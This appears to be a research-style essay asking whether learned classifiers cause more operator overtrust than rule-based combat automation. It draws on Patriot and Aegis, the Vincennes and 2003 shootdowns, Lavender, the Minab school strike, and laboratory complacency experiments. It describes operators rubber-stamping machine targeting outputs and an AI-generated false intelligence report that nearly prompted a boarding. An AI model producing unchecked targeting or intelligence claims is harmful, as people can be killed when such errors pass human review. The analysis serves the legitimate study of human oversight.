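# Do machine-learning classifiers deepen automation bias compared with rule-based combat automation?

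## Rules, learned classifiers and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking other evidence. Psychologists documented it among pilots in the early 1990s. Air-defence crews have a version of the same problem, because since the 1980s they have worked with computers that label objects on radar as friendly, unknown or hostile and can, in some modes, fire on the hostile ones. Those computers followed rules that people wrote, but some of the labelling is now done by machine-learning classifiers, which derive their criteria from training examples. Many writers expect operators, the people who see the system's output and can accept, reject or stop it, to overtrust classifiers more than they overtrusted the rules.

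### How a rule-based system labels a track

Rule-based automation classifies or engages objects according to conditions that people wrote, such as limits on speed, altitude and radio identification. Two American examples are well documented in public sources. Patriot is the Army's ground-based missile defence system, and Aegis is the Navy's shipboard counterpart. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares their functions using documents from 1987 to 2003, so it describes both systems as they were then. Each starts from a track, an object that the radar has detected and is following. Both systems have much the same evidence about a track: its position, speed and emissions, and whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a radio challenge to which friendly aircraft reply automatically.

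| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | The operator judges each track by location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions | The same |
| Automatic identification | Three settings, called doctrines, which the crew can switch on singly or together. One sends IFF challenges within a chosen area, one assigns an identity from location, speed, IFF reply and course, and one removes false tracks such as weather | One mode assigns an identity from location, speed, IFF reply and emissions |
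| Automatic selection, manual firing | "Auto SM": the system picks out threatening tracks and notifies the operator, who engages | "Semiautomatic": the system picks out and ranks threatening tracks, and the operator engages |
| Automatic firing | "Auto-Special": the system fires on threats that meet set parameters, and the operator can halt it | "Automatic": the same |

Identification and firing can be automated separately, so a crew can control firing while leaving target identification to the software. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003, a person confirmed the engagement of a track that the system had misidentified.

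The Department of the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the field manual used for the Patriot column, describes how the system scores aircraft. Before the battle the crew enters its criteria: volumes of airspace from which friendly or hostile aircraft are likely to come, prohibited and restricted volumes, corridors of safe passage, a "minimum safe velocity", and whether jamming counts as a hostile sign. The software adds a set number of points when a track meets a friendly criterion and subtracts points when it meets a hostile one. It recalculates the total every few seconds and uses it to label the track friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The crew cannot change the point values, but it can choose among three sets of them, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. A valid reply to the military IFF challenge called Mode 4 overrides the total and immediately makes the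 track a "true friend".

The real values are in a classified companion manual, so this example uses invented ones. A track first appears in a hostile-origin volume (−40) and is jamming (−30), but it is flying inside a safe-passage corridor (+25). Its total is −45, so if the cut-off for "hostile" is −60, the screen shows "unknown". The aircraft then drifts out of the corridor and loses the 25 points, which brings its total to −70 and changes the label to "hostile". Anyone who has the criteria and the points can trace the change to a single rule, and can also find the error if someone entered the corridor's coordinates wrongly.

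A second set of written rules determines what Patriot may do with each label. In automatic mode, Patriot may engage unknown and hostile tracks in an area marked "weapons free", only hostile ones under "weapons tight", and none under "weapons hold". If the drifting aircraft in the example had been in a "weapons tight" area, a difference of 25 points would have changed it from safe to engageable.

Operators could overrule most labels by hand, but the Department of the Army called automatic identification "the preferred method of operation". It said that well-chosen criteria gave identities faster, more reliably and more consistently than people did, and left the crew free to watch for special cases. The idea that the machine is usually right and a person mostly monitors it therefore dates from rule-based systems, before machine learning.

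On Aegis ships, the crew's specifications for Auto-Special serve a similar purpose. Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, explain that Auto-Special is meant to cut reaction time and human error when a fast anti-ship missile appears very close to the ship. They also simulated the eleven people in the ship's air-defence team, using a weighted sum of course, speed, altitude, signals, origin and IFF mode to imitate how people classify contacts. The simulated officers need 600 points to call a contact hostile at the lowest threat level and 450 at the highest. So a weighted sum with an adjustable cut-off can describe Patriot's software and, roughly, a trained officer. It also describes the last step of many learned classifiers, though their weights come from a different source.

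### How a learned classifier produces a label

A learned classifier is a program that assigns labels such as "tank" or "hostile" using patterns extracted from training examples instead of written rules. Its developers collect examples, such as drone photographs, that people have labeled "tank", "truck" or "bus". The program starts with arbitrary weights and guesses a label for each example. A training procedure compares each guess with the human label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this until the guesses stop improving. The learned distinction between tanks and trucks is spread across the weights, which may number in the millions, and it could depend on the turret or on the churned mud where the tanks in the training photographs happened to stand.

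Given a new image, the program computes a score for each class. Designers usually scale the scores to add up to one, for example 0.83 for tank, 0.12 for truck and 0.05 for bus. A threshold then turns the scores into a label. In this example, the operator's screen shows "tank" if the threshold is 0.80, but shows nothing or flags the image as undecided if it is 0.90. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a lower one finds more of the real tanks but also mislabels more buses as tanks. The threshold is itself a written rule and is easy to read, unlike the process that produces the scores.

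The scores compare only the classes on the list. If this classifier is shown a tractor, its three scores still add up to one, so it may well label the tractor a tank with a fairly high score. A more general problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, such as summer photographs in training and snow in the field. Rule-based systems have a similar problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot's protocols, displays and software were a poor match for the war in Iraq, because they suited heavy missile attacks rather than a sky with many friendly aircraft.

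A system is opaque to a person who cannot tell why it gave a particular output, so it can be opaque to one person and not to another. A Patriot operator who has never seen the point values may be unable to explain a label that an engineer could work out on paper. With a large learned classifier, the engineer may be unable to explain the label either.

Fielded systems often combine the two methods. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which American units use to identify targets, as a mix of computer vision, machine learning and data integration. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* describes putting machine learning into each Aegis-equipped platform so that the combat system can adapt without a lengthy software upgrade. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the move towards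 combining the methods is fairly clear. In a mixed system, a learned component might supply the label "drone", and a written rule might then place every drone within ten kilometres in the queue for engagement. Comparing rules with classifiers then means comparing two parts of the same system, and the operator, who sees one symbol on one screen, may not know which part of it came from which method.

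### What counts as automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts the standard demonstration of automation bias, a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which, during an engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, although their instruments contradicted the advice. One quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Acting on wrong advice from an aid is called a commission error. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert, as when a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alarm sounded, though the altimeter shows the drift.

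Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if evidence against the machine's advice was available to the operator. A pilot who follows bad advice that no available instrument contradicts has therefore made an error but has not shown automation bias. They distinguish a weak form, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator sees it and defers to the machine anyway. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, because a person who had no chance to check the evidence did not neglect to do so.

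Excluding hopelessly overloaded operators from automation bias is hard to reconcile with complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little to notice when it fails. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. A busy operator is then the typical case of complacency, but the exclusion means that an operator with far too much to do doesn't count as biased. These operators differ only in degree, and many operators in combat will be near the border between the two.

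An operator can rely heavily on a good aid without being biased. Suppose an aid labels 100 tracks and gets 98 right, while an experienced operator working alone would get 90 right. An operator who accepts all 100 labels relies on the aid completely and makes two errors instead of ten. Both are uncaught errors, meaning machine errors that the operator also fails to correct. On the first, every other source agreed with the aid, so more diligence would not have helped. On the second, a display within reach showed the track answering as a civil airliner. Only the second is automation bias, which is weak if the operator never looked at the display and strong if the operator looked and accepted the label anyway. To separate the two cases, an experiment must record what else was on the screen, as well as counting acceptances or uncaught errors.

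How much an operator should rely on an aid of a given accuracy also depends on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects the system looks at. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in thirty days of the 2003 war, while the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties. As a simplified example, suppose that each sortie passed a Patriot radar once, and that the system wrongly labelled one friendly aircraft in a thousand as hostile and recognised all nine missiles. It would then have produced 41 false "hostile" labels and nine true ones. Although it was right about 99.9% of friendly aircraft, more than four out of five of its "hostile" labels would be wrong. An operator could reasonably rely on its "friend" labels but should be very slow to rely on its "hostile" ones.

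### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and either can occur without the other. An operator may distrust a system but still use it because the procedure requires it or because only eight seconds remain. Another may trust it completely but still check every label because the ship's rules require a second opinion. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol in 2003 was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, so it is hard to tell from the outside whether protocol or trust produced a given keystroke.

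Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's performance in the situation at hand. The contrasting failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. As an example of aversion, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 even though, by their account, Aegis had identified it correctly. They add that the two failings are not ends of a single scale, because an operator without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms, although strong bias does rule out strong aversion.

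Calibrated trust lies between them, and means that a person's trust rises and falls with the system's actual performance. Calibrated confidence is a property of the machine. A classifier has it if its scores match how often it is correct, so that about 90% of the outputs it scores at 90% are right. The training described above doesn't guarantee this, and a classifier can assign scores of 0.99 to images and misclassify one in five of them. Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. An operator can ignore well-calibrated scores, or can learn from experience that a poorly calibrated classifier's "99%" means about 80% and trust it accordingly.

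### The argument that classifiers make it worse

The case for expecting more overtrust from learned classifiers goes like this:

1. Learned classifiers are more reliable than rules in normal use, and reliability breeds overtrust.
2. Their failures are stranger and harder to anticipate.
3. Their reasons cannot be read.
4. So they produce stronger overtrust than rules did.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin offer some support for each premise. They quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people made significantly more bias errors with automation of constant high accuracy than with automation whose accuracy varied. They observe that errors by current AI tend to be plausible falsehoods, which are harder to notice than an obvious breakdown. They also link concern about automation bias to the "black-box nature" of modern systems. But none of this evidence compares a learned classifier with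 a set of rules doing the same job, and the conclusion depends on that comparison.

The first premise has to account for the rise in trust, while the second and third are better read as explaining why trust would not fall again when it should. Strange failures do not by themselves raise trust. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often turn against it even when it still outperforms them, as Jovchevski and colleagues note from the literature on algorithm aversion, so an obvious and bizarre error might push trust well below what the classifier deserves. Premise 2 therefore supports the conclusion only if the failures are rare enough, or plausible enough, for operators to miss them. Premise 3 does not by itself raise trust either, because one operator who sees a label without a reason may defer to it while another starts checking.

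Some researchers attribute automation bias to overtrust. Others think people use the machine's output as a shortcut because checking is tiring, whatever they believe about the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues trace the second view to work by Skitka and others, who in 2000 found only a weak relation between believing that computers decide better and making commission errors. In earlier experiments by the same group, where contrary information was easy to reach, such beliefs strongly predicted compliance. If that pattern holds in combat, beliefs about a classifier will matter most when the contrary evidence is already on the screen. When the evidence takes effort to find, workload and fatigue may matter more than what the operator thinks about how the label was made.

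The comparison "than rules did" is also difficult because trust in rules varied. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and a later study described its crews as "trusting the system without question". Aegis had nearly the same functions, as the table shows, but the Navy had several sailors working on the identity of a track even when the system was in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference to doctrine, training and staffing. A comparison of classifiers with rules that does not hold those constant could easily measure the difference between two services instead.

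This conclusion is about trust, and operators who overtrust a system more can still have fewer disasters. If a rule-based system makes ten errors and its operators catch half, five get through. If a classifier makes two errors on the same tracks and its operators trust it too much to catch either, two get through. The classifier's operators are worse at catching errors, but the outcome is still better, at least while conditions stay the same.

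Defenders of learned classifiers reply that a classifier can attach a confidence score to each label, so operators can trust labels with high scores and check the rest. They argue that realistic testing would reveal the conditions in which the scores are misleading, and that training would teach operators to recognise those conditions.

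## What combat has shown about each kind of system

Only a few combat cases have enough of a public record to compare, and most became known because people died. The important facts in each case are what the machine got wrong, what the operator could see, why people accepted the output, and what changed afterwards. Official inquiries and decades of study cover the rule-based cases, but much of what the public knows about the recent AI-assisted cases comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

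### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, cites the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, which found that the operators had about a minute to decide. Coco adds that they could have overridden the classification and that they trusted it partly because they lacked proper training.

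It is less clear what evidence the Patriot crew could have used to override the system's label. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, Ding cites the Defense Science Board's finding that Patriot's IFF equipment performed poorly. Ding argues that this left operators with very little time or information to overrule a label, and doubts that a more experienced crew would have reduced the risk much. Writers on automation bias often cite the Tornado shootdown as an example. The crew certainly made a commission error, but if Ding is right, it is a doubtful example of automation bias, because bias in the strict sense requires that contrary evidence was available to the operator.

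Some commanders responded to the Tornado shootdown by ordering their launchers into standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode with no launcher ready to fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this arrangement failed about a week later. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's work on Patriot operators after the shootdowns. In Hawley's account, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor flew towards the supposed missile, but its seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead, and the pilot was killed.

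Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. According to Ding, when Patriot radars were close together and tracking the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to produce the trajectory of a nonexistent missile. The system then applied its written rules to this "ghost track" as it would have to a real one.

Sources differ on how automatic the Tornado and F-18 engagements were. Hawley blames both on the Army's habit of running Patriot in automatic mode, but specifies the mode only for the F-18. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode during the 2003 engagements that a person confirmed. That description fits the Tornado best. The British finding that the crew had a minute to decide is consistent with it, although a crew in automatic mode would have had the same minute to stop the launch. A person probably fired at the Tornado,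 and the software at the F-18.

If so, the two shootdowns had different human causes. The Tornado's crew died because people accepted a wrong label. In the F-18 case, the tactical director had not yet decided to fire at anything and misjudged what an order would do in that mode. More distrust of the software might not have helped, since commanders had put the launchers in standby because they distrusted it. An Army board of inquiry still recommended a reprimand, concluding that the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that conclusion hindsight bias. Whether the F-18 shootdown is a case of automation bias depends on whether the director did have enough evidence.

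Hawley set out the laboratory's explanation of both shootdowns in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Patriot's designers had automated every function they could and left operators to watch the process and override it when it went wrong, which people find very hard to do well. The crews relied on the automation more than was warranted, but the team was careful not to blame them too much because they had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army's board criticised training that consisted of rote drills, and accused both developers and users of "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

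### What the Army knew beforehand

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where targets are much easier to misidentify. Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 indicated that its engagement rules were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The first guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

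The Army changed its mind about Patriot's automatic mode after the Gulf War of 1991. Crews had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles faster than they could by hand, so they switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army came home very confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that applied existing research on people and automation to air defence. He urged the Army's system and training developers to be cautious with automatic mode, but did not persuade them. Twelve years later, a technical specialist who had investigated the shootdowns in the Iraq war told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in that war.

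Hawley is not a neutral judge of that forecast, but the test record supports it. Operational tests between the two wars had produced some of the same kinds of incident. Ding quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that testers had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. The IFF trouble had also appeared in exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that it had never led to a robust fix. Hawley himself says the field is good at predicting what kinds of errors will occur, but poor at predicting when or how many.

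Testers and psychologists anticipated these failures, but the crews at the consoles, who most needed the warning, never received it. The failures of written rules are therefore not necessarily easy for operators to anticipate. A learned classifier may well be harder for its engineers to predict, but its operators could be in much the same position as the Patriot crews of 2003.

In response to the shootdowns, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army also added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This gave crews the second look they had wanted from standby, without turning an order to get ready into an order to fire. Training began to include incidents like those of 2003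 and taught crews to query the system about its labels, though courses did not become much longer. Similar incidents still occurred in later operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### The Navy's opposite preference and the Vincennes

The Navy taught its Aegis crews to doubt their equipment. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns sailors that the IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning and tells them to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that doesn't reply. The Army's 2002 guidance, by contrast, stressed how little time crews would have to make decisions about ballistic missiles.

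A crew that distrusts its equipment may still fire just as quickly. The same Navy manual adds that, if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual appeared three years after the Navy's own disaster, so it is weak evidence of what the crew involved had learned.

That crew served on the cruiser Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis. On 3 July 1988, while the ship was fighting Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz, Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on its radar. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, reported that it was descending towards them, and decided to fire about four minutes after it first appeared. All 290 people on the airliner died.

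Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Going by Ding's summary, the Navy's investigation, known as the Fogarty report, appears to support only the narrower claim that Aegis supplied accurate data, including altitudes that showed the aircraft climbing as an airliner would. The altitudes were evidence that the aircraft was civilian, but the crew still had to draw that conclusion themselves. The Vincennes is therefore a weaker example of people rejecting a machine's correct identification than it first seems.

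The reason the crew reported a descent is still disputed. Official investigators pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misread evidence that doesn't fit. Ding puts more weight on the display. Aegis showed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators in the middle of a battle had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA, had argued for such an indicator during development. His managers objected, with some reason, that display space was limited and that the width of the radar beam could distort the calculation.

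Somebody may have read out a falling range as a falling altitude. Kristen Ann Dotterway reconstructed another possibility in a 1992 thesis. The airliner began as track 4474. Aegis then automatically changed its track number to 4131, which another ship had assigned, and gave 4474 to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked for an update on 4474 would have received correct data about the naval aircraft, which was descending.

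If Dotterway is right, the crew believed the computer and received no alert that the number now belonged to another aircraft. The shootdown would then show misplaced reliance, although other writers use it to illustrate algorithm aversion. The official inquiries blamed human error above all, and the Navy's investigation cleared the captain. Ding notes that the investigation's 153-page report never mentions RCA.

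### How much control operators had left

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that automation had made human control of air defences largely meaningless before machine learning entered the debate. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems from around the world and studied failures involving four systems that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft, including the Vincennes and Patriot cases.

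Bode and Watts argue that human control lacks meaning in two ways. In a given engagement, the system is too fast and its task too complex for the operator to deliberate. Over several decades, militaries have also delegated one task after another, turning operators from active controllers into supervisors whose remaining roles are "minimal but impossibly complex". According to Bode and Watts, nobody openly decided this was acceptable. Everyday practice set an unspoken standard, which now undercuts international talks on how much control people should keep over autonomous weapons. They want a treaty to require that operators understand how a system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and can scrutinise the output.

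Hawley has made a similar complaint from inside the Army. American policy required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley writes that in practice people could treat "having a warm body" at the console as enough to meet the requirement.

The evidence shows more clearly how human control can become nominal than how often it does. Bode and Watts chose incidents that ended in disaster, and a catalogue of technical features cannot show how many bad engagements operators stopped. More human involvement is not always possible, either. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a salvo of ballistic missiles, because people who had to approve every shot might be overwhelmed.

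Still, if operators already accept almost every output, as in their account, trusting a classifier more than the rules would hardly reduce their scrutiny. The number of uncaught errors would change mainly because the classifier made more or fewer errors than the rules did. The argument that classifiers deepen automation bias applies more strongly to crews like the Navy's, in which several people still examine a track.

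### Lavender in Gaza

Among the recent cases, Lavender comes closest to a learned classifier that mislabelled people. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that the Israeli military had used the system early in the Gaza war to rate how likely individuals were to be militants. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, summarises two of the magazine's main findings, that there was evidence the system made errors as much as 10% of the time and that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its decisions. The magazine also reported that an officer might spend about twenty seconds on a target, mostly to check that the person was a man.

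The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If this account is accurate, officers had no machine-generated label to approve without checking.

If the magazine's account is accurate, a list of 1,000 names would contain up to 100 people who did not belong on it. Checking that the target is male would catch very few of them, because civilian men also pass that test. Whether the officers showed automation bias depends on whether the file behind a name held contrary evidence that they had time to read.

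The reported error rate also makes overtrust a less obvious explanation. People who knew that up to one name in ten was wrong, and approved the names anyway, may have understood the system's accuracy fairly well. Their fault would be accepting that many errors. Better information about its accuracy would not correct a choice that they, or their commanders, had made knowing the error rate. The published accounts don't make it possible to separate what the officers believed about Lavender from what their superiors expected of them.

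### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent, while American reports commonly give at least 120 children. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) recounts that a preliminary US military investigation found American forces responsible.

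American planners used the Maven Smart System in the war on Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Anthropic's language model Claude ran within it. The Decoder credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports a smaller role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

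The error that investigators have described predates both programs. The Decoder, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the relevant computer systems did not communicate and the note never reached the people who needed it. An analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and finds an outdoor play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. The wrong label was therefore an old record that no one had updated, and these accounts do not describe a classifier mistaking an image of the school for a naval base.

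There is more dispute about what the people approving the strike could see. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers who had only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless somebody compared current satellite photographs with older ones. It is unclear whether anybody asked for that comparison. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

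A third version comes from Bloomberg's reporting on the unreleased Pentagon review, as relayed by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The review reportedly lists overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. The newsletter's headline, which mentions only AI, is much stronger than that finding.

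CNN's sources describe people overriding a correct warning from software, which is nearly the reverse of automation bias. Bloomberg's sources describe people leaving software to do work that analysts once did. Both accounts could be true of the same organisation. Planners in a hurry might trust a machine's list of targets, which saves them time, and ignore its warnings, which would slow them down.

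Part of the response has been to add more software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Keating adds that Palantir, which makes Maven, upgraded the system to recheck the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation. By contrast, the Army's main technical change to Patriot after 2003 was to require a person's consent where the software had been able to fire alone.

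### The false report on a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported, citing four anonymous sources, that American forces had come close to boarding a Chinese vessel in the Middle East earlier that year (relayed in The Straits Times: *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). An intelligence report prepared with the help of AI had wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. Keating notes that military planes were already in the air.

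Keating thinks this looks like a textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that CNN's report does not explain how the analyst used AI or how anyone found the mistake. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components, or it may have accurately summarised a source that was wrong. The analyst may or may not have had contrary evidence. Without those details, the case shows only that a false AI-assisted report travelled a long way up the chain of command before somebody caught it.

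Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, gave Keating a more cautious interpretation. She said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. Overtrust could plausibly grow this way, but her point applies most directly to chatbots, which write an explanation to go with the conclusion. A classifier that labels a track "hostile" gives no explanation, so evidence about chatbots may not apply to classifiers.

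### Why the cases are hard to compare

At most one of these cases involved an error by a learned classifier:

| Case | What was wrong | Where the error came from | Error by a learned classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | An aircraft labelled as an anti-radiation missile | Written rules | No |
| F-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Radar interference, which written rules then processed | No |
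| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing airliner reported as descending | The crew's reading of accurate data, perhaps after a change of track number | No |
| Lavender, 2023 onwards | People wrongly listed as militants | The system's ratings, according to +972; Israel disputes this | Probably, if the reporting is right |
| Minab, 2026 | A school listed as a naval facility | An old intelligence record | None reported |
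| Chinese ship, 2026 | Cargo described as nuclear components | An analyst using a chatbot | No; any machine error was in generated text |

Even Lavender cannot be compared directly with Patriot, because the tasks differed so much. Patriot crews had about a minute because they believed a missile was approaching. The school at Minab was a fixed building on a site the United States had known about for years, and the urgency came from the plan of attack. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds around the clock. That figure gives an idea of the load, but not of the time spent on each target, because staff can review many at once.

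Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that AI targeting support differs in kind from automated air defence. Air defences act within narrow limits that people set in advance, while AI produces its own verdict faster than anyone can question it. This contrast combines two differences, in how the machine reaches its output and in how much output people must check. An entirely rule-based program could also propose a thousand targets a day and leave its reviewers just as short of time. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress that September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. If the reason is speed, their warning also applies to any other sufficiently fast source of targets.

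Pressure from commanders or from combat is another explanation that has little to do with the type of software. Hawley holds that the command climate reinforced what the Patriot crews had learned in training. The crew of the Vincennes was in a gunfight, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the Stark, a year earlier. CNN's sources on Minab cited expediency. Approvals given under such pressure are weak evidence that operators trusted the software.

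Outdated data would cause errors in either kind of system. A written rule that selected every site on a list of naval facilities would have selected the school at Minab, and everyone could have read the rule without noticing the problem. AI may still have made the old record more dangerous, because a system that searches all the files at once can bring many neglected entries into use on the same day. This effect of scale would occur even if no operator trusted the machine more than before.

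Secrecy affects the newer cases most. The findings on Minab reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited Bloomberg's report that top Pentagon officials intended to hold back the internal report until after the November elections. Until an official account appears, outsiders must rely on unnamed people who may have reasons to blame the software or to protect it. Sources still disagree about the engagement mode in the Patriot shootdowns, even after British and American inquiries, a Defense Science Board report and years of laboratory work.

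Hawley and Ding count Patriot's failures differently. Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal gives two shootdowns in 11 engagements, or 18%. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents against 12 engagements, or 25%, and includes one in which an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Neither figure includes wrong labels that crews noticed and rejected, because those labels did not lead to engagements. Without a count of them, it is impossible to say what share of Patriot's errors its operators caught. For Lavender and Maven, even the number of engagements is not public.

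## Does higher reliability produce more overtrust?

In a laboratory, unlike in combat, experimenters decide when the machine fails, so they can count the failures that people miss. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits, and the results can help show whether higher reliability leads to overtrust. Whether learned classifiers are more reliable than rules is a separate question that requires data from fielded systems.

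### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a PC-based flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant through four half-hour sessions for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

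*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the Navy, gives more detail on the same design with 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which the pointer on one of four gauges drifted away from the centre. The routine caught 14 of them (87.5%) at the high setting and nine (56.25%) at the low setting. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. Half of the constant-reliability group had the high setting throughout and half had the low one, while the other group alternated between the two. Average reliability was therefore just under 72% in both groups, which differed only in whether the reliability changed. After the fourth block, the alternating group was catching more than 80% of the routine's failures, while detection in the constant group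 stayed low.

In the constant group, people whose routine caught 87.5% of malfunctions were about as good at spotting its failures as people whose routine caught 56.25%. The difference was not significant, which the experimenters found somewhat surprising. If the groups were of equal size, only six people worked at each level, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It supports the idea that an aid with an unchanging record makes people more complacent, but not the idea that a more reliable aid does. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite similar evidence for the premise.

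The experimenters explained that people form an early opinion of a device and then stop revising it, a habit the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. A device that behaves the same way every time encourages this habit. The habit was also hard to break. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last twenty minutes of the final session, people who had worked with constant reliability began to catch more malfunctions, but still caught fewer than the alternating group.

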